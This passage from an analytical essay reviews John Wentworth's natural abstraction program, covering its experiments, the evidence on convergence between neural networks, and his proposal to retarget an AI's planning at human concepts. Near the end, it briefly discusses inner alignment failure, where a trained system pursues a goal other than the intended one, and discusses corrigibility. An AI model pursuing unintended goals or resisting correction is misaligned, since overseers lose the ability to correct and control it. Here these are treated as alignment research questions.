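That program did not appear in 2022, but Wentworth tried two smaller experiments. The first used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. It seems a sensible place to start, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and people who watch it soon pick out recurring objects such as the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. A method that recovered such objects from the raw cells would have been some evidence that computed abstractions match human ones.

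Wentworth and another researcher, Jeffery Andrade, both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life. Wentworth wrote in the 2022 update of *The Plan* that it "basically did not work", but he didn't say what they had looked for or where the calculation failed. The failure counts against the methods of the time, but without these details it is hard to conclude anything about the hypothesis.

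The second attempt went better. Wentworth tried to calculate abstractions that were "local", a term he did not define, inside an image-generating neural network, and reported that this worked "quite well". Two years later, he added that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that his criterion for success had been to "move any stuff in any natural way at all".

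He did not write up either experiment. He said he had learned what he needed for the moment and that theory was the bottleneck again. He estimated that running a computational experiment and exploring the results takes a few days or perhaps a couple of weeks, and that a round of theory takes far longer. He noted that theory had gone faster than expected that year and practice slower, which can be a sign that a theory is losing contact with reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

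### The reviewers' complaint

Jenner, Lang and Chan were more worried. In their 2023 review, they pointed out that the project had gone almost two years since its announcement without a major test of the hypothesis, although such testing was the original reason for developing the theory. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. The reviewers accepted that some experiments need theory first. But researchers who study trained networks were already making progress on whether different systems learn similar things, and the reviewers weren't sure that the program was much closer to a major test than at the start. They sketched a preliminary experiment of their own.

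Wentworth said he loved their ideas, which resembled the checks he had run on digit networks the previous summer. He said he ran experiments to help him find the right answers, not to provide "some impressive defensible proof". He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form outsiders could inspect. He was still working out details for which it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

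This last point has some merit. The theory had no error bounds in early 2023, so nobody could have worked out how large a mismatch in a real network should count against it. But it is a weaker excuse for leaving finished experiments unpublished. A short account of a two-week experiment can't take very long to write, and a description of the Game of Life failure might have helped somebody else find the problem. The reviewers had made a similar point about Wentworth's proofs, that it is reasonable to leave work for others to finish, but they won't automatically do so.

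### The image editor

Natural latents supplied the missing error bounds later in 2023, and Wentworth and Lorell decided it was time to build a product. Wentworth had explained why in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating his application to the Long-Term Future Fund. Wentworth had spent years writing up results, but almost no one had usefully built on the technical work, and fewer than half a dozen people had found technical problems in it. He hoped a product would give a better signal than other people's commentary. Making money would be a useful part of that signal, though he didn't want to devote himself to running a company.

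Habryka was not entirely persuaded. He thought six people seemed a decent number, and didn't know whether relativity or quantum mechanics had needed more. He also thought publishing proofs helps researchers check their own beliefs. Wentworth agreed in principle, but was optimistic about products as an alternative. He said that if he and Lorell were doing their jobs well, "even kinda-hacky products" should be able to do things nobody else could do at the time.

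They chose to build an image editor. A network that generates images builds each picture from internal variables, and some of these may be natural latents over well-separated parts of the picture. Changing such a latent should change everything that depends on it in a coordinated way. In the earlier bicycle photograph, changing the latent for colour should repaint the whole frame and leave the road as it was. Other people had built editors that worked on a network's internal variables, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better than the variables in those editors, so that users would seem to be adjusting the things in the picture directly. One of their goals was to move one person's head.

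They took a standard image generator and tried to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap, as Wentworth put it in the 2024 update of *The Plan*. This meant skipping the usual rounds of trial and insight and trying the easiest and hackiest option at every turn. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but they expected to learn something useful even if it failed.

The work took three to four months, from late 2023 into early 2024. The editor did not work very well, but Wentworth was more troubled that he and Lorell "did not actually get much useful feedback signal". They came to see the project as "a pretty major mistake".

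Their strategy probably made this outcome more likely. An edit that moves the wrong part of a picture could mean that natural latents don't match human concepts. It could equally mean that the network doesn't keep the relevant latent in one place, that the researchers divided the picture into the wrong parts, or that a crude search picked the wrong variable. If every step is a shortcut, a failure doesn't show which step to fix. A smaller test with a known answer would have been less exciting but easier to learn from. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, though it does count against Wentworth's expectation that the theory was ready to support even a rough product with unusual abilities.

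A reader asked how the result fitted with the image experiment that had worked "quite well" in 2022. Wentworth replied that the degree of success was about the same both times and that "our bar was just quite a lot higher this time around". He had therefore described similar results as a success in one update and a failure in another. This is fair when the goal changes, but he published no edited pictures and no measure of how often an edit did what the user wanted, so outsiders cannot compare the two experiments or judge how far either one fell short.

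### Fluids and a calculation with a known answer

Wentworth and Lorell then spent several weeks of 2024 trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. A simulator can't follow every molecule or small eddy, so engineers decide which summary statistics to keep at each scale and write separate code for each level. A method that found the right summaries automatically would make this work unnecessary, and Wentworth thought that, ideally, it would make existing fluid simulators obsolete. Such a method would be easier to test than the image editor, because engineers could compare its accuracy and the computation it needs with those of existing simulators, rather than judge whether an edit looks natural. By the end of the year, the work had "not yet yielded anything notable", and Wentworth noted that it had its own gap between theory and practice.

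Wentworth and Lorell published one numerical experiment that year. Earlier examples had started from a likely latent, such as the bias of a die, and checked that it met the conditions. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, they showed how to construct a latent without knowing in advance what it is. Suppose someone has three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To replace the first batch, they infer a plausible bias from the other two and generate 500 new rolls with it. They replace the second and third batches the same way, each time using the other two original batches. The three new batches together are the latent. The new batches approximately share the die's bias with the original rolls, but not the random variation in individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if any good natural latent exists over three or more variables, the errors of this one are at most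 a fixed multiple of that latent's errors.

They checked the method on an artificial system in which a single normally distributed quantity produces 24 measurements, each with independent noise that has half the quantity's standard deviation. They compared the original quantity with the latent that their method constructed from the measurements alone.

| Error, in bits | Original quantity | Constructed latent |
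|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, using one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, using all but one | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The constructed latent does about as well as the true one, so the method passed. The error in the middle row is large because one measurement narrows the quantity down to a standard deviation of about 0.45, while all 24 narrow it to about 0.10, a difference of a factor of 4.4, or 2.14 bits. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 would reduce the error to about half a bit. Because the constructed latent has an error of 2.13 bits, the theorem also implies that no latent over the 24 separate measurements can have both its mediation and redundancy errors below about 0.13 bits.

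This calculation checked the mathematics in a system small enough to solve exactly. When a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model, Wentworth said he expected researchers to work differently, finding a candidate variable inside the network by any available method and then checking whether it met the conditions. He thought the resampling method would mostly be useful for ruling out better candidates, for instance when designing a toy environment with known latents in which to train a system. He had previously thought of such calculations as the central use of the theory. The reader then asked whether one would check the conditions by sampling lots of data or by examining the network's mechanism, which Wentworth called "a big open question". One of the program's goals in 2021 was a way to check whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction, and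 three years later it was still undecided how to test the conditions in a network.

By the end of 2024, he and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator, and he said they might write more about it later. He reported no result from it in the 2025 update.

### Pixels or words

Both projects used image generators when most researchers who studied the insides of neural networks were working on language models. Wentworth called the field's focus on language models a mistake, which started a long argument in the comments on the 2024 update.

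Wentworth is interested in the patterns that exist in the physical world, and he studies networks to find out which of those patterns they represent. Pixels are fairly simply related to physical objects, whereas text consists of symbols that people have already produced from their own high-level concepts. If a researcher finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model, it is complicated to work out what that implies about actual humans and dogs. A relationship between the human and dog parts of generated photographs is more direct evidence, for example about where dogs tend to be in relation to people. To find it, the researcher will also have had to work out how the network assembles a dog from lower-level patterns, which is what Wentworth most wants to understand.

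One critic replied that the subject matter of the training data hardly mattered for most of the field's questions, such as why networks become modular, how they correct errors in their own activations, and what their learning algorithms prevent them from finding. The critic expected much the same answers for a network trained on photographs as for one trained on text, since both kinds of data are closely tied to the structure of the universe. Wentworth answered that he cares whether an AI kills actual people, not whether it writes about doing so. The critic thought interpretability was nowhere near ready for such questions. Wentworth agreed, and blamed the focus on language models for making it look so hard to connect a network's internals to the outside world.

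Another critic argued that images are harder than text, the reverse of Wentworth's view. A photograph is a grid of coloured dots that depends on camera angle and lighting, and a viewer has to recognise a chair in it before doing anything useful with it. Text already names the chair. Wentworth saw this as a reason to avoid text, because a theory of abstraction needs to explain how to get from dots to chairs. A third commenter partly supported him, arguing that many of our simplest and most robust concepts are nouns, which a language model receives ready-made in its input, so there is little to discover about where they come from.

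They also disagreed about whether interpretability techniques work better on larger models. One commenter had heard that they often do for language models, perhaps because larger models have more structured representations. Another doubted this and leaned slightly towards the opposite view. A third suggested that there is a workable range of sizes, because very small models are too primitive to work in recognisable ways and very large ones can hold a vast number of fine-grained features. If size does help, a small image network may be a poor place to look for clean concepts. One suggestion was to try the method on vastly oversized image models, though that might take more computing power than a program of this size has.

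The first critic conceded that images and fluids were sensible choices for Wentworth's own question. That seems right, and it leaves the larger charge against the field with much less support, because a researcher can look for general laws of learning without studying images. The choice does have a drawback for the program: the AI systems that alignment researchers worry about mostly work with language, so a success with images would still have to carry over to them. Wentworth worries more about whether findings about today's language models will carry over to future systems. If a future system amounts to a society of models talking to one another, the relationship between its text and its effects on the world could change so much that those findings are no longer relevant.

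### A magnet on paper

The program's next test case was the Ising model, a standard simplified model of magnetism. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally*, a post from December 2025, offers an argument rather than a calculation or a simulation, and calls its own proof "hand-wavy".

The model is a large grid of atoms, each pointing up (σ = +1) or down (σ = −1). Neighbouring atoms have less energy if they point the same way. At temperature T, the probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to

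exp( (J/T) · Σ σᵢσⱼ ),

where J is a positive constant and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. Each term involves just two adjacent atoms, so the formula splits into many small local pieces, which makes it practical to work with. At low temperatures, nearly all the atoms agree on a direction. That consensus is a long-range signal, since a small patch of the grid is enough to infer it, and distant patches are otherwise independent. In the program's terms, it is an approximate natural latent.

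The post claims that the local pieces remain once someone knows the consensus direction. Learning a global fact like this could link every atom to every other, but the argument avoids this by adding one term per atom, σᵢ/τ, to the exponent. Physically, these terms represent a weak magnetic field.

1. With N atoms, the sum of all the σ's is close to either +N or −N, up to a constant factor, and varies around each of these values by roughly √N.
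2. Choose τ much larger than √N and much smaller than N.
3. Among the arrangements that point mostly up, the extra terms barely change the relative probabilities. Between "mostly up" and "mostly down", they make an enormous difference.

With a million atoms and τ = 30,000, for example, the new factor varies by about 3 percent among typical "up" arrangements, but is about 10²⁹ times larger for "up" than for "down". The result is almost exactly the original distribution restricted to "up", and it still consists of local pieces.

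Wentworth's earlier argument about exponential families had failed because he could not show that a network stays sparse after conditioning on its summary, and this is one system in which it apparently does. An observer could use one patch to update a belief about the consensus, then use that belief to predict a distant patch without modelling the atoms in between. But the argument requires the two possibilities to be far apart compared with the variation around each. The post says that many systems, but not all, meet this condition, and that the others must have some other kind of structure. It also never defines how close the approximation has to be. The Ising model is among the easiest systems in physics to simulate, so a numerical check on a modest grid could easily have shown how well the claim holds and where it begins to fail.

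### Tests that remain open

In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell outline a "mind-first" line of research. They would train a network on images or video of real physical systems, work out how it represents them, and repeat this with other architectures and datasets to see whether the representations converge. This resembles the 2021 convergence experiment, except that the researchers would not know the right abstractions in advance. Wentworth and Lorell describe the area as wide open. Other groups have meanwhile compared independently trained networks, but without using the natural latent conditions.

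They are held back by the lack of a theory of how structure in the data ends up in a network. They suggest starting from singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. A commenter objected that the basic version describes an idealised learner that considers every possible solution. Real training moves in small steps from its current position. It can find a solution whose parts each help a little on their own, but it may never find one whose thousand parts are useless until all are in place. If so, what a network represents depends partly on the route its training took, which could make two networks trained on the same world differ.

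In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell also proposed a simpler test that needs no neural network. It would search ordinary datasets for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two, a sign of a stochastic natural latent, and then calculate the deterministic constraint that the three share. The proof meant to justify the second step failed soon afterwards. Lorell's 2026 proof justifies it, though with a very loose error bound. Other people's numerical work with the conditions, such as Harwood and Gillen's search over pairs of binary variables, concerns whether the theorems are true.

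One reader of the 2025 update complained that the program looks at a few cases and jumps straight to a general theory, and recommended studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly. Another saw a better understanding of "some extremely toy cases" but a great deal about concepts still to explain. Wentworth and Lorell get feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems. This can expose a bad definition, as the die and gas examples have, but it is a much weaker test than a prediction about a system whose abstractions nobody has chosen beforehand.

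## Evidence from independently trained neural networks

The program has published no test of convergence, the 2021 claim that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. Most of the evidence on convergence comes from other machine-learning researchers, who have compared independently trained networks since at least 2015 for their own reasons.

### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called its internal activations. The lists from two networks may have different lengths, and the fifth number in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore treat each list as a point in space and compare which inputs lie close together in each network. Mutual nearest neighbours is a simple measure of this kind.

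1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and record a point for each input.
2. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in the first network, then do the same in the second.
3. Count the inputs that appear on both lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all n inputs.

Suppose k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is 3. If the nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are a dog, a fox and a rabbit in one network, and a dog, a rabbit and a sofa in the other, the networks share two of the three, so the score for that photograph is 2/3. With n photographs, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

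### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that this happens because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

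Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar activations. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better, but the score reached only 0.16. This means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours for each image and its caption, when chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably comes from what captions leave out.

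They also gave a mathematical argument for convergence. Some networks learn by working out which observations tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity such a network assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ].

If every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one underlying event, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, and the two networks learn the same similarities. That is a strong assumption, because a caption omits most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that a reviewer gave Huh and colleagues. The theory of natural latents fits this situation better because it is meant for observations that each have many details of their own.

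### Swapping a fact between language models

Two networks can have similar geometry without one being able to use the other's activations. In *Plato's Key*, a post from Stanford's Hazy Research group, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether one language model can use another's activations. A model given "The capital of Germany is" answers "Berlin". They took a second model's activations at the word "France", converted them, and substituted them for the first model's activations at "Germany". They counted the swap as a success if the first model then answered "Paris".

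The conversion is very simple. If z is the donor's activations, and μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the donor and the recipient, the replacement is

μ_B + s · R(z − μ_A),

where R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and s is a single scaling factor. Between models of the same width, a rotation preserves all angles and relative distances, so it can't correct for a difference in shape between the two sets of points. Cheng and colleagues calculated R and s from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested the conversion on facts about other subjects. They used 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 pairs, and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds.

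| Activations put into the recipient | Swaps that produced the intended answer |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own, from the other subject | 55% (median) |
| The donor's, rotated and scaled | 41% (median) |
| Controls, including random rotations | at most 2.2% |

The converted activations worked about three quarters as well as the recipient's own, which are the fairest comparison. More flexible conversions rarely helped. A trained neural network did significantly better than the rotation for one pair and worse for 11. Converting from model A to model B and then to model C was nearly as accurate as converting directly from A to C, as one would expect if all the models arrange these facts in much the same way. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 main directions in each model, they retained 74 percent of the accuracy.

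This is strong evidence that language models represent such facts similarly. It covers only one kind of knowledge, and the main test used only facts that both models could already recall. But in a further test, converted activations recovered 18 percent of the facts that the recipient model stored but failed to recall on its own. Two days later, Trask (2026) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, writing that 99.99 percent of training extracts what people already have. Nothing in the experiment supports that figure, and even in the best pair of models, fewer than half of the swaps worked.

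Other studies provide similar evidence. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole passages) from one model's space to another's without any matched examples, so the method had to rely on the overall shape of the two sets of points.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved a concept from a text-only model into one that also processes images. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that makes it more likely to output that word. They fitted a rotation on 1,446 of the 13,369 words that the two models shared, then used it to convert the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog", two words they had left out of the fitting. When they added the converted difference to the second model's activations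 for a photograph of a dog, its answer was "elephant". This experiment is closer to the program's question because it isolates one concept. But the researchers defined the concept by a human word, and the second model was trained on text as well as images.

### How much the choice of measure matters

Some of the apparent convergence between vision and language comes from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can seem more similar even when they have nothing in common. Many measures give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions per input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives two 30-layer models 900 chances of a high score by luck, compared with 100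 for two 10-layer models.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and each time reran the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point at the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled versions exceeded. They then checked how closely each measure still tracked the language model's ability, using 204 pairs of the same kinds of model that Huh and colleagues had used.

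| Measure | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, which compares all pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

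*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account of what converges. Counting neighbours differs from the other two measures in that it is local and ignores exact distances. To separate these two properties, the paper compares models' minimum spanning trees, the sets of n − 1 links that connect all n points with the least total length. This comparison covers the whole space but still ignores exact distances. The share of links common to both trees rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

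You et al. then reduced the weight of shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 10 percent difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent. The lengths of shared links therefore seem to differ by roughly 10 percent or a little more, which is not a large mismatch. However, the advantage of larger models shrank as the standard became stricter, so there is much less evidence that distances are converging.

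*Plato's Key* does not contradict this. Its rotations work only if distances roughly match, but Cheng and colleagues compared language models with one another, while these two studies compared them with vision models. Agreement seems fairly close between language models and looser between language and vision models.

High scores can also be misleading when comparing text models. McCann (2026) compared separately trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The features that sparse autoencoders found in them had a standard matching score of 98 percent, but an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. The two models' coordinates differed by an essentially random rotation, and reversing it fixed the problem.

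A closer match between converted and target activations doesn't always make a conversion more useful. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Adding a small trained network after the rotation raised the average similarity from 0.65 to 0.77, but the probes transferred slightly less well.

The way models learn may explain why the representations of text and image models match only loosely. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn to predict their representation of one observation from another. They proved that two such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the paired observations always show the same scene. For text, a suitable pair would be two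 captions of one photograph. Ordinary language models learn from different parts of one document, which may describe different things. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs describing the same scene, had representations closer to those of leading image models than any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters.

This is the kind of theorem Wentworth wanted in 2021, one about what learners will have in common, and it came from outside the program. Its use of pairs also resembles the redundancy condition, since the pairs encourage a network to keep what two views of a scene share. But the theorem covers only one family of training methods. These networks differ greatly from ordinary language models, which suggests that convergence depends heavily on the training method, as we would expect from the comparison with sharks and dolphins.

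### Similar geometry and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell use this evidence as motivation in their 2025 paper. They note that people can learn each other's words from a few examples and that networks contain many concepts people can interpret. They add that Huh and colleagues' results, along with success in combining parts of different networks, suggest that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations". They infer that convergence is to a large extent the default, and that the mathematics to guarantee it is missing. "Largely" was too strong for vision and language, given a score of 0.16, but it seems reasonable for language models since *Plato's Key*.

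The evidence supports the natural abstraction hypothesis because the hypothesis predicted it. If capable networks had unrelated internals, that would have counted heavily against Wentworth's hypothesis. But the evidence is not a result of the program. None of these experiments tests the natural latent conditions, and the program's theorems did not predict any of the numerical results. The general prediction was also not entirely new in 2021. As Huh and colleagues describe, researchers had shown by 2015 that the early layers of one vision model could be joined to the later layers of another with little loss of performance.

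Similar geometry also doesn't show that two networks share a natural latent. Suppose both store every pixel in the left half of each photograph. Their similarity score would be perfect, but most of those pixels can't be worked out from the right half, so the stored information is not redundant. Networks can also share a natural latent without similar geometry. If one network stores a gear's speed as a number and another stores it in a shuffled lookup table, either representation determines the other exactly. But speeds that are close together in one are scattered in the other, so the neighbour score would be near chance.

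Similarity scores compare whole inputs with each other, while mediation and redundancy concern what the parts of an input reveal about one another. To test for a natural latent, researchers would have to choose the parts, find a candidate variable in the network, and measure the mediation and redundancy errors in bits.

Still, the rotations are relevant to one of the program's open problems. The theorems allow any reversible recoding of a natural latent, including the scrambled messages that Jenner, Lang and Chan warned about, but in practice a single rotation is often enough to translate between language models. The theory does not explain why the codes are so similar, though the similarity is encouraging for researchers who hope to read them.

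*An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* (2026) criticises both Wentworth's hypothesis and the Platonic one for assuming that reality has natural "joints" which any capable intelligence must discover. Even the standard example, the derivation of thermodynamics from the motion of molecules, depends on how finely one divides up the possible states, which different observers could do differently. The theory of natural latents survives this criticism because it already allows the right summary to depend on the timescale and on how one divides the observations. But its theorems apply only if two minds make similar choices about these things. Networks trained on human photographs and text may meet this condition simply because people have already made those choices.

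### Concepts inherited from people

Nearly all the networks in these studies learned from text people wrote or pictures people took. Their agreement could come from learning the same human concepts, even if a mind without access to human data would not find those concepts in the world.

Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this pattern produces the circle in simple word embeddings. Any model that learns these statistics will tend to arrange the months in the same way.

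The yearly cycle comes from the Earth's orbit, so an alien astronomer would recognise it, but the division into twelve months is a human convention. Language models learn both from the same text, so agreement between models can't show which of the two comes from the world.

Vision models are better evidence, especially models like DINOv2 that learn from pictures without captions or labels. In a study by You and colleagues, every vision model matched every language model better than chance, so shared text can't be the whole explanation. Human choices can still affect the result, because people decide what to photograph and usually put something they have a word for near the middle of the frame. Captions also seem to strengthen the agreement. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, the CLIP vision models, which learn from captioned pictures, matched language models more closely than the other vision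 models did.

Similar performance doesn't guarantee similar concepts either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each generate a single image. A network found by open-ended evolutionary search and one produced by ordinary training can generate the same image with very different internal organisation. The task is deliberately tiny, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in networks that do many tasks well. But the result is an example of Quine's point that identical outputs can have different internal explanations, and it shows that the search method can affect a network's internal organisation.

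### Agreement with people

Even if AI systems converge with one another, they might converge on something other than human concepts. Comparing networks with brains is one way to check, and the results are mixed. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports that vision models account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area, a figure that has hardly changed in ten years. Models that score above about 70 percent on a standard image-classification test tend to match these neurons less well than weaker models do.

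The mismatch is also lopsided, because researchers can predict neurons' activity from a network's activations better than the reverse. This suggests that networks have many features that brains lack, though the two do seem to share a small number of important dimensions. Mineault still treats convergence as the default and considers the exceptions worth studying for what they reveal about brains. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) more directly disputes the idea that all sufficiently capable systems converge on universal representations. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal experiences it.

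A model could group objects as people do but match the activity of their neurons poorly, because human concepts are not the same as neural activity. Mineault cites one study in which agreement with human behaviour kept improving with more training data while agreement with neurons levelled off, and another in which the most accurate models matched human judgments less well. Most of these comparisons use pictures of objects and don't test whether people and AI systems share concepts such as fairness.

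### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could investigate where shared concepts come from by using a simulated world in which they control every source of information. This world might contain soft blobs that move and clump together under an invented force, with no close equivalent in everyday life. The researchers could then train three groups of networks, varying the architecture within each group.

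- The first group learns from video taken by randomly placed cameras, so that nobody chooses the subjects.
- The second group learns from a different simulated sense, such as touch.
- The third group learns from written descriptions by artificial speakers with an awkward vocabulary. For example, one word might mean either a fast blob on the left or a slow blob on the right.

People who had never seen this world would also watch the videos and sort the blobs into kinds. Before training, the researchers would choose pairs of observations, such as two regions or two stretches of time. After training, they would look for variables in each network with low mediation and redundancy errors over those pairs, and check whether the variables in one network determine those in another.

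If the world's structure produces the concepts, the camera and touch networks should find the same variables, and people should sort the blobs the same way. The text networks might learn the awkward words, but they should also recover the natural groupings, because those help predict what the speakers will describe next. If concepts are mostly inherited, the text networks should agree closely on the speakers' categories, while the camera and touch networks should have little in common. If all the networks agree but people sort the blobs differently, that would be evidence that AI systems converge with each other, but not on human concepts.

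The hardest part would be measuring mediation, which requires knowing how much information two videos still share once the candidate variable is known. Nobody can calculate this exactly for real-world footage, but it should be possible in a sufficiently simple simulation. The researchers could also check in advance that the simulated world contains good natural latents for the networks to find.

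## Whether shared concepts would be enough to align an AI

An AI could share every human concept and still be dangerous. It might understand exactly what people mean by *tree* without caring whether any trees survive. Wentworth needs four premises to get from a correct theory of abstraction to an aligned AI.

1. Some concepts are natural whoever is observing the world.
2. Those concepts are enough to express what people value, or some other goal that would be safe to give an AI.
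3. Researchers can find the relevant concepts inside an AI system.
4. Researchers can then point the system's planning at them.

### Retarget the Search

Wentworth described the last step in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. People who proposed elaborate training schemes often said these would work better with good interpretability tools. He argued that good enough tools would make the schemes unnecessary.

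"Search" here means a general ability to work out a plan for a given goal. In the comments, Wentworth describes a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party. The colleague applied the same planning ability to each new goal. If a trained network has a similar ability, some part of its internal state should hold the current goal. Retargeting would then take three steps.

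1. Find the network's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the search process and the place where it takes in its goal.
3. Write the concept into that place.

Suppose training has produced an assistant that plans how to get high ratings from its users. It probably has a concept of what a user really wants, because that helps to predict the ratings. Researchers would replace the goal of high ratings with this concept, and the assistant would apply the same knowledge and skill to the new goal. A planner also sets smaller goals, such as finding a phone number to book a room, but Wentworth would change only the "outermost call", the goal that all the others serve.

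If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the danger that a system trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. Wentworth is much less hopeful about simply rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he puts the chance that this approach would work at roughly 10 percent, even though he expects systems trained this way to have the right concepts. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes, and training steers the system towards that concept instead of the one the raters had in mind.

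Retargeting doesn't settle which goal to choose. Wentworth would not want to try it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. But he also wants the system to be capable enough to keep its target when its model of the world changes, and he doesn't say what level of capability would satisfy both requirements. He expects that researchers would have to build the target from the network's concepts because they wouldn't find it there ready-made. They would also have to repeat the edit during training, so that a system with the wrong target never gets the chance to act.

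### A change of target

The 2021 version of *The Plan* targeted human values themselves. In the 2022 update, Wentworth kept this as the long-term aim but wanted to find out which of several nearer targets an AI could naturally express. The candidates included human values, doing what the user means, imitating people, and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).

He had mostly ignored corrigibility until then. Lists of what a corrigible AI should do looked to him like a grab-bag of tricks, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found the idea hard to reconcile with an AI that maximises expected utility. He also thought an AI with the right values would accept correction to whatever extent people wanted it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied in a conversation with him that if people value being able to correct an AI, then anyone who tries to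 express human values mathematically has to solve the mathematics of corrigibility too.

Wentworth then reread the institute's results and found them less discouraging than he remembered. He also found an older argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that builds another AI, and knows it may make mistakes in building it, would want its creation to accept correction. Aliens building an AI would want the same, so corrigibility might not depend on the details of human values.

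One reader thought this argument was circular. If corrigibility is not a natural concept, AIs that build other AIs would not use it. They might instead put their own values directly into the AIs they build, leaving no examples from which to learn the concept. Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility was possibly "A Thing", and he did not start working on it. He thought that either a mathematical definition that held up or finding the concept inside an AI would settle the question.

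The change makes the second premise easier to satisfy, since one safe and natural target would be enough. It also raises the question of whether a natural target would be safe. When a reader argued that doing what the user means was the most promising target, Wentworth largely agreed but said it was still unclear how safe that target would be.

### Concepts and the observer's goals

Alfred Harwood disputes the first premise in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He argues that when two minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. For instance, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to reply that it applies only to minds with similar senses, so in his main example both minds have the same senses.

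The example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. An agent moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. Agent A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, A could store a separate instruction for each square. If its program has to be short, it will group the squares into top and bottom. Agent B scores for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the rim, so a short program for B will group them into block and rim. The agents have the same world, senses and memory limits, but they form different concepts because they have different goals.

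Harwood worries that defenders will keep adding conditions until the hypothesis is only that identical systems form identical concepts. Wentworth replied in the comments that only the environments have to be similar. He said that different senses delay convergence, but that people eventually acquired concepts of infrared and radio waves even though they can't see either. He added that a standard way to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals or constraints don't converge, as long as those systems were capable of a wide range of tasks.

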